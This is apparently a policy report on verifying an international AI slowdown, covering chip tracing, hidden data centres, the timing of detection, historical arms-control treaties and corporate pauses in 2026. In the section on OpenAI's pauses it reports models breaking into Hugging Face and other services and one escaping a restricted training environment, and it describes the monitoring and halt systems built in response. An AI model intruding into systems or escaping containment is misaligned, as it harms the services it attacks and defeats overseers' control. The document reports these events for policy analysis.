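Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million, or 5%, untraced. Inspectors would also need to know where the chips are, and Epoch AI has located only the large facilities that hold about 15% of them. The AI Futures Project expects governments to do better by using intelligence agencies. A comment on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the project's estimate that China could divert 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States clear evidence. That range assumes competent American enforcement and a year of Chinese preparation.

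Data centres are recognisable in satellite images mainly by their cooling equipment. In one test, software recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in satellite images and missed every smaller one, though the test included only four of these. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends using such images alongside other evidence, since permits and company publications are not enough by themselves.

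The table shows how quickly hidden sites of different sizes could perform 10^24 operations, the most that the MIRI treaty allows for training a new model. The times are for H100 chips running at full speed, so real training might take two or three times as long.

| H100s at the site | Power | Time to reach the limit | How easy it is to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 3 hours | Difficult to conceal |
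| 10,000 | 10 MW | 28 hours | Usually visible to satellites, unless the owner hides it |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 12 days | Has cooling like that of a hotel or supermarket |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 4 months | Fits in a 12-metre container |

A container of chips could therefore break the treaty's limit within about a year. That would still be far too little computing for superintelligence, which the AI Futures Project thinks would take more than a decade to build even with 1.5% of the world's compute. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a state works hard to conceal them. Several such sites could support a serious project, though each adds builders, suppliers and staff who might reveal it.

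Better algorithms weaken the system even if nobody hides another chip, because they reduce the computation a project needs. At the rate Scher and colleagues cite, a fall of two-thirds a year, a project that needs 10,000 chips now would need about 1,100 in two years and about 120 in four. It would shrink from a site that satellites usually find to little more than a container. If restrictions on research slowed the fall to one-third a year, reaching 120 chips would take almost 11 years. How long chip inspections stay useful therefore depends heavily on whether governments can also slow progress in algorithms, which is much harder to observe. Better chips and training methods that need less communication would shorten that time further.

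### Time to answer a violation

Detecting a violation is useful only if the other side still has time to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a country that is six months ahead and pauses together with its rival. If the rival secretly resumes work at the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to draw level, because it has less to copy as the gap closes. But both countries' stocks of chips keep growing during the pause, so a rival that starts cheating later catches up sooner. It would need only 8.6 months after a year of compliance, and 5.7 after two years. An inspection system that took ten months to find a violation would therefore find one that began at the start of the pause before the rival caught up, but would be too late for one that began a year later.

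Detection need not be certain to deter cheating. In Gan's example, a country gets 2.5 if both keep the agreement, 3.2 if it cheats successfully and 1 if its rival catches it in time and the race resumes. Cheating stops paying when the chance of detection, p, is high enough that

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 3.2 = 2.5, so p ≈ 32%.

At that level, a government that cheated anyway would still succeed about two times in three. The threat deters a government that weighs costs and benefits as the model assumes, but gives little protection against a reckless one.

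As the time to respond shrinks, inspectors have to work faster, which costs more. Gan finds that after about 19 months the necessary monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to the two countries. Halving the cost of monitoring delays that point to about 32 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. If both countries also carry out equal, verified safety research, the point moves from 19 months to about 26. All of these periods are shorter than Plan A's main pause, which lasts five years.

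These figures are illustrative and may be too pessimistic for Plan A. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. In Plan A, its growth rate after 2034 implies a doubling every one to three years, so the time to respond would shrink more slowly. Gan also assumes that being overtaken during the pause is a decisive defeat. But in Gan's calculations, a leader that waits the full three years before restarting is still the first to reach AI better than the top human experts. A secret advance would be worthwhile only if a temporary lead were valuable in itself, for instance because a country could use it to attack its rival.

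### The danger of accumulated chips

Davidson's "dry tinder" objection is that the later the agreement collapsed, the faster the resulting race would go. In Plan A, governments hold software progress back from about 2030, but compute grows roughly 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. He reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. On that basis, an explosion that would have taken a year might take two weeks in 2033 (25 times faster) and less than a day in 2040 (about 600 times faster).

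By Kokotajlo's rule of thumb for how compute affects research, the year would shrink less, to about six weeks in 2033 and four or five days in 2040. Governments would still have hardly any time to react.

How much this matters depends on what would happen without Plan A. Davidson accepts that someone who expects a race to end in extinction anyway has little to lose from a faster one. But if a chip shortage would have prevented an intelligence explosion and the risk of extinction was only 10%, Plan A would have created the conditions for a disaster that was otherwise unlikely.

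Plan A replies that both sides would destroy the new chips if the agreement failed. Davidson doubts that they could do so quickly enough. If detecting a violation took days, the cheating state might already have finished what it was doing, or might have copied its models and methods somewhere safe before losing its data centres. It could also secretly disable the switches or send troops to defend the sites. If a third power such as Europe reached the frontier, it might put some data centres within American reach and others within Chinese reach, so the United States would have to rely on China to destroy some of them.

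He is most concerned that governments would choose not to destroy the chips. Fear of retaliation deters a nuclear attacker, but under Plan A it would discourage the victim of a violation from acting. If the United States cheated and China destroyed American data centres, China would expect to lose its own. Each country would be left with the older chips it had kept in storage, and the United States would have ten times as many of these as China. China would also have to destroy the factories and robots that could quickly replace the chips, and by then those factories and robots would make up most of the physical economy.

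The evidence of a violation might also be unclear. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that radar can show missiles in the air, but a government might learn of a dangerous AI project only from experts who disagreed with one another. The critique adds that a government could destroy the chips for other reasons, such as a belief that its own economy would suffer less.

Davidson suggests that reliable AI systems could carry out the destruction without human approval. That would keep people from hesitating, but Plan A predicts that regulators will not trust AI until 2039, after most of the tinder has accumulated. A false alarm could also wreck the world economy before anyone could intervene.

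Davidson leans towards limiting hardware first and letting software improve slowly. A government that later finds this too risky can bring more chips into use, whereas one that has built enormous data centres will be very reluctant to destroy them. Plan A, however, favours adding chips over improving software, which limits what covert projects can copy. It also lets companies use large models whose reasoning people can read, while better software may depend on reasoning that people cannot read. Davidson is unsure which course is safer. His argument is strongest for the early years of an agreement, when governments know least about whether inspections and the threat of destruction will work.

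### Four earlier agreements

Earlier attempts by rival states to control dangerous technologies depended heavily on what a cheat could gain and how soon others would notice. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group of Chinese and Western researchers, also draw on past cooperation in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*. They think verification could widen the range of risks on which the United States and China work together.

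The Baruch Plan was never adopted, so no state had the chance to violate it. In 1946 the American envoy Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority own or control every dangerous stage of atomic energy, beginning with uranium mines. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working, and no country could veto punishment for a violation. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first and rejected the plan. It tested its own bomb in 1949.

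Moscow benefited from staying out because the agreement would have kept it in second place while its rival had a monopoly. Goldstein and Salib warn that China could reason similarly about any deal that preserved the American lead. However, the United States leads in AI by only months, and Plan A would impose the same ceiling on both countries. American satellites can also watch for large data centres, whereas in 1946 neither side could see far into the other's territory.

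Cheating was easiest under the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which banned an entire class of weapons but provided for no routine inspections. The Soviet Union helped sponsor the convention and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, which employed tens of thousands of people. When anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The Russian government did not admit to the programme until 1992.

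The Soviet Union could hide its biological weapons programme because a laboratory that grows germs for weapons looks much like one that makes vaccines. Much AI research is similarly hard to classify, and the smallest hidden data centres would look like ordinary buildings. Frontier training is easier to detect because it needs scarce chips and a lot of power, but that will change if better algorithms make small sites sufficient for it. The Soviet case also suggests that relying on whistleblowers is risky, since the programme had tens of thousands of staff and stayed largely hidden for well over a decade.

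Neither side could gain much by cheating on the START treaties between Washington and Moscow. The first, signed in 1991, and New START, signed in 2010, limited missiles, bombers and warheads that inspectors could count. New START allowed each country up to 18 inspections a year. A hidden stock of a few dozen warheads would have made hardly any difference, because the other side could still retaliate with hundreds. A 1989 American assessment, cited by Gan, separated collecting information from judging whether a violation mattered and having countermeasures ready in time. Large nuclear forces made it much easier to judge violations and to have countermeasures ready.

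Large data centres resemble missile silos in that satellites can find them and inspectors can count what they contain. But a chip's danger depends on the software it runs, and unlike a hidden warhead, a small AI project could improve until it overtook everyone else. Nuclear arms treaties also show that good inspections are not enough to keep an agreement in force. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023 because of its conflict with the West over Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026. A crisis over Taiwan could likewise lead a state to suspend its participation in an AI agreement, even if both sides had fully complied.

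The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, was the most successful of the four. Almost every country obeyed it because doing so was cheap. Industry found substitutes, a fund helped poorer countries pay for them, and members restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out. These restrictions are a better model for trade pressure than a general threat against China, because nearly all the large producers applied them together and only to the chemicals and related products. AI has no substitute that would give a country the same wealth and military power, so a country would give up far more by obeying an AI agreement.

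The protocol also gave its members time to correct violations. Emissions of CFC-11, one of the banned gases, began to rise after 2012. Scientists reported the increase in 2018 and later traced much of it to eastern China. The authorities there acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell again. The ozone layer could survive six years of undetected cheating by a few factories. In Gan's example, a country that kept to an AI pause would have at most a year to discover a violation and respond.

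## What companies and governments have done under competitive pressure

No rival countries have yet agreed to slow AI development, so nobody knows whether such an agreement would last as long as the Montreal Protocol has. But in 2025 and 2026, companies and governments repeatedly had to decide whether to hold back while their rivals carried on. Those decisions are the best test so far of the claim that competitive pressure always overrides restraint.

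A company that delays a faulty model may lose nothing by waiting, so the delay is weak evidence of how it responds to competition. A company or government has clearly resisted competitive pressure only if it accepted a real loss to rivals and kept accepting it. It has clearly given in if it dropped a precaution and cited competition as a reason, but many cases fit neither description.

### Promises that gave way

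Companies have yielded to competitive pressure most clearly by dropping written promises. In February 2025, Google removed from its AI principles a pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. In announcing the change, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika described a global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead.

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards a dangerous model needs. The new version lets OpenAI relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, and it must announce the adjustment publicly. Even with those conditions, OpenAI's requirements now depend partly on what its least careful competitor does.

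Anthropic gave up more in February 2026, when it weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy. The 2023 policy had promised to pause the training of more powerful models if the company's safeguards fell behind. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Under the new policy, a company with a lead would delay development until it could argue strongly that it had contained the risk of catastrophe, or until the lead ran out. Anthropic thus wrote into its policy what models of racing predict, that a company slowing down alone can wait only as long as its lead lasts.

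These changes show what the companies were willing to promise, but not how they act when a danger appears. Nine months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic delayed a model even though no rule required it to.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some of their work in the second half of 2026.

| Company and month | What it held back | For how long | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
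| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | 2 weeks, and longer for its largest planned run | The Hugging Face break-in and Astra's hacking ability |
| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | A research model had gained limited internet access |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least 6 weeks | Better security and alignment |
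| Anthropic, November | General release of new frontier models | Until its filters against misuse improve | Misuse |
| Anthropic, November | Use of each new frontier model in capabilities research | 14 days each time | An experiment in limiting recursive self-improvement |

Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. Reinforcement learning comes later and rewards the model for completing tasks well.

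OpenAI's August pause began as an emergency response to its models breaking into Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company immediately stopped research jobs in which frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a safer and more limited way of running code, then checked each kind of work before letting it restart. On 18 August, many jobs involving Astra were still waiting to restart. OpenAI said the new security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

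Some of that cost will continue. OpenAI now uses detectors that inspect a model's internal activity, and larger automated investigators that follow up on anything suspicious. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models, though the figure varies a lot between jobs. If the system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff can't show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work. A rival that skips such monitoring can use the computing power for research or customers.

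OpenAI paused even though its closest competitor, Anthropic, did not. A few days earlier, Anthropic had published a report and said that a pause on its most capable models was unnecessary if it followed the report's safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). This is evidence against the strongest form of the pessimists' claim, that no company will slow down unless its rivals do.

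However, OpenAI also had selfish reasons to stop. Another break-in could have brought lawsuits, lost customers and government action, so spending two weeks on repairs may have made business sense. In early September it began releasing Astra, the first model it had rated a "critical" cybersecurity risk. A second Fortune (2026) article reported that OpenAI's agents were by then producing more than three days of research output for every day its human researchers worked. We cannot tell from this case whether OpenAI would have kept to a pause that made it fall behind its competitors.

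On 20 September another model escaped from a restricted training environment, and OpenAI stopped its most advanced training again, having already paused in August, as TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reported. OpenAI had evidently restarted some work in August before its containment was good enough. It may have hurried because of competition, or its engineers may have made an honest mistake. By November it had cut frontier training off from the live internet and built a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. OpenAI also requires a review before staff can use a research model, and another before release.

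### Six weeks, or two to three days

Anthropic's November delay is better evidence of restraint, because no accident forced it. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company moved the start of pretraining from November to January, and that Dario Amodei said it would wait longer if safety work had not progressed enough by then. Anthropic also gave up this time when it was making unusually fast progress. A few weeks earlier, METR had estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before.

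Lotz reported that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. If Anthropic's lead over its closest rival were three months, six weeks would use up about half of it.

The AI Futures Project's forecasters estimate from their model that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or about 5% to 7% of the six weeks. Lifland says they think the model slightly underestimates this effect. The effect is small because Anthropic has not stopped its research. While the big run is on hold, staff can keep testing methods on smaller models and apply what they learn to the run.

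Amodei and the forecasters can both be right, because they are measuring different things. A rival may get a better model to customers six weeks before Anthropic does, while AI development overall is delayed by only two or three days. A company that slows down voluntarily may therefore lose a lot of business for a delay that makes hardly any difference to safety, unless it uses the time well. Anthropic says it wants the time to secure its model weights and improve alignment, which could be worth more than the delay itself.

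The experimental 14-day waiting period would delay dangerous capabilities longer than postponing the training run, if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress. It also requires the company to give something up each time a new model is ready.

The hold on general releases has no end date, so it could become the most expensive of Anthropic's measures. A company earns little from a model it can't sell, and its customers can switch to competitors. But the developer can still use a withheld model for research once any waiting period is over, so a hold on releases protects people from misuse more than it slows the race.

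Investors did not obviously punish the delay. Anthropic's shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Newly listed shares can move that much for many reasons, so the rise does not show that investors welcomed the news. According to Martin, Sam Altman said in September that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's stock listing. That may have disappointed its shareholders, but a company can postpone a listing without slowing its research.

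Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its lead for the sake of its mission. Anthropic has so far kept to the November delay, but holding back will be harder in January, when it may have to choose between extending the delay and keeping up with a rival's new model.

### When competitors try to slow down together

Companies find it easier to accept a precaution when their competitors accept it too. At the end of September 2026, six AI companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI company attended the meeting. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the accord has four layers of oversight and that the White House was considering making it binding.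 Amodei says the accord also encourages steps similar to Anthropic's use of embedded evaluators.

The accord came from an administration that rejects a slowdown, and the six companies signed it within three weeks of Amodei's first essay. Competition is evidently not a major obstacle to shared audits. But audits take up little of a company's time, and the published terms do not limit how fast a company may develop models. We cannot tell from the accord whether the companies would have signed one with such a limit.

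An agreement on the pace of AI development would also face a legal obstacle. On 18 September, a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

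Under American antitrust law, customers who prove that such an agreement harmed them can recover three times their losses. Showing that rivals behaved alike is not enough. Leaders of the other three companies backed Amodei's call within 24 hours, which might look like coordination, or they might simply have been responding to the same essay. Good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had barred its members from competing on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court held that competitors may not decide for themselves that competition is too dangerous.

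Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering talks about safety, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Regulators could, for example, tell companies that they may share accident reports but may not agree on release dates. Antitrust law would still apply to companies that used safety as a cover for keeping prices high. However, guidance describes only what regulators intend to do, so private customers could still sue.

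OpenAI has promised to develop standards with other leading companies, with or without government support. It also wants compatible international methods for deciding when development should slow or stop. Agreeing on how to test a model would carry little legal risk for rivals, but agreeing on when to stop building models would be much closer to what the subscribers allege in their suit. It is too early to tell which side the courts will favour, but the suit has already given cautious company lawyers a reason to advise against such talks.

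### Holding models back in Washington

The US government has been more willing to interfere with frontier models than its speeches suggest. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework giving officials access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly said it did not create a licence. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and it did not allow them back until 1 July. OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

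Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice. A company that has seen a competitor's models disappear for 19 days has good reason to treat a "voluntary" request as an order. The Information reported that in early November the administration was still refusing to release details of how the framework worked.

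The government held back the products of a leading American company despite competitive pressure, which shows that officials can act within days when they want to. But the restriction lasted less than three weeks and covered only the use of finished models, so the company could keep training new ones. Rivals also can't trust restraint that depends on unpublished decisions, because nobody outside knows when it will begin or end.

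The Pentagon, by contrast, opposed Anthropic's limits on military use of its AI. Anthropic wanted assurances that the armed forces would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers through whom an enemy might spy on or sabotage military systems. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, though it said its contract also ruled out those uses.

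The courts have reached different conclusions. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and in mid-November the ruling still stood.

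Anthropic kept its limits for months even though this hurt the company, which makes it one of the better examples of restraint. It was still able to raise $81 billion on the stock market in November. But the limits concern how a customer may use a model and would not slow anyone's research. Safety researchers want developers to be able to restrict a model's behaviour, but the government made that ability part of its case against Anthropic, which is a warning to other companies.

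### Delay in Brussels and haste in Beijing

The European Union wrote its AI rules before competition became as intense as it is now, then began to postpone some of them. Under its 2024 AI Act, rules for "high-risk" uses, such as choosing whom to hire or lend to, were due to apply from August 2026. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the chip-machine maker ASML and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The European Commission refused, but in November it proposed postponing these rules until as late as December 2027. It also proposed postponing the rules for AI built into products such as medical devices from August 2027 until as late as August 2028.

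The Commission said that the technical standards companies needed for compliance were not ready, and it presented the change as part of a wider effort to cut costs and make European business more competitive. Late standards would have been a problem even without foreign rivals, so competition was only part of the reason. The Commission kept the main duties on developers of general-purpose models, which had begun to apply in August 2025. Competitive pressure led to a concession on everyday uses of AI but had less effect on the rules for frontier models, perhaps because few European companies build them.

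China's government plans the AI transition more openly than any other. It is deciding in advance how fast AI should spread and who should use it, with the goal of speeding up adoption. Its AI Plus programme, which the State Council set out in August 2025, covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The programme aims for AI agents, smart devices and similar applications to be in use across more than 70% of the areas it targets by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030.

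China has kept some AI rules despite its race with the United States. Companies must pass a security assessment before they offer the public certain generative AI services, and since September 2025 they have had to label AI-generated content. These rules partly serve the Communist Party's control over information. Governments seem to keep the rules that protect what they care about most, and neither Washington nor Beijing has yet made controlling the pace of frontier research one of those priorities.

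### What Trump and Xi agreed

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. They expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the first two meetings produced new bodies for trade and investment, a plan to lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods, an extension of the trade truce to 10 January 2027, and better communication about AI risks.

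In September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. They also promised to speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could stop disputes from getting worse. Such a channel would be useful if, for instance, an American model broke into Chinese computers and Beijing had to decide quickly whether the attack was deliberate.

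Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Trump administration uses the phrase for AI in general. A US-China dialogue on "super intelligence" may therefore not be about machines that far exceed the best humans, let alone about delaying them.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This understanding is much broader than the 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden, which covered human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

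It is also vague, since Bessent did not explain what counts as a major operation or how either country would check on the other. The Chinese account is even more general. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) reports Xi's call for the two countries to guard against AI's security risks and keep it under human control, but mentions no agreement about military decisions. *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's version describes no specific safety mechanism either. On the same day, Trump told the other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI.

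Neither country had to give up any progress for these agreements. Generals usually want to stay in command of their own weapons, and a channel for reporting incidents requires almost nothing of either side. Bessent said that the military understanding had nothing to do with competition, and that American companies needed to keep their lead. Diplomacy has succeeded where the two sides' interests already coincided, so it is not yet known whether either would accept a loss to reach an agreement.

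Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further limited China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. The most advanced Nvidia chip that China can buy under licence is still the H200, which Bessent called second-tier. He said China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own chips.

### How the American calls sound in China

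Chinese commentators interpret the American calls for a slowdown in light of these restrictions. In September, experts told the state-run Global Times that Americans were trying to contain China. One of them, Li Yong of the China Association of International Trade, called the talk of runaway risk a face-saving excuse for companies that had invested hugely without gaining an overwhelming advantage. Zhou Mi, a researcher at an academy for international trade, said Americans assume that other countries would treat the United States as it would treat them. He wanted the large economies to coordinate instead.

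The foreign ministry's answer was milder. Its spokesman Guo Jiakun said that fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would hinder global governance of AI, Qi reports. Guo did not reject limits on AI in principle, and Xi has gone further by twice calling for international cooperation. In July, Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries should share rules and technical standards, and in November he asked the United States to coordinate on safety.

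The suspicion has some basis, since Amodei called in his September essay not only for a slower pace but also for stronger chip controls and for action against Chinese companies that train their models on the outputs of American ones. But a state-run newspaper chooses which experts to quote, so their comments are better evidence of what Beijing wants the public to hear than of what its officials would accept in private.

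The analyst Ma Jihua predicted that no company would really slow down. OpenAI had already paused some of its training for two weeks by then, and two months after his prediction Anthropic delayed its next model. Nothing since has proved him wrong if he meant that no company would slow down enough to change the race.

### What short delays can prove

The events of 2026 show that restraint is possible under competition. OpenAI stopped some of its training while Anthropic carried on, Anthropic later postponed a model although no accident had forced it to, and the US government withdrew two leading American models even though it says it must win the AI race.

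These cases give much less support to the hope that companies could hold back for long. Anthropic's delay of six weeks or more is the longest halt to frontier training in the table, whereas Amodei would like an extra year or two for safety research and Plan A would take about ten. Waiting also becomes harder over time. In the first weeks a company may lose little, because it is making repairs it would have had to make anyway. After several months, its customers have seen better models from competitors, and those competitors have made offers to its researchers. No company or government has yet accepted disadvantages like these for years to slow frontier AI.

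The companies that paused were also the ones best placed to do so. OpenAI and Anthropic make the strongest public models, and a leader can lose some ground before anyone overtakes it. A company or country that is behind has more reason to use a leader's pause to catch up, and there is no comparable example of one that chose to wait.

The public record probably also makes the companies look better than they are. They announce their pauses, and Anthropic announced its delay in an essay that also promoted its proposals for legislation. They have no such reason to announce that they shortened a test because a rival was about to release a model. Embedded evaluators could reveal such decisions, but outsiders still get most of their information about the pauses from the companies.
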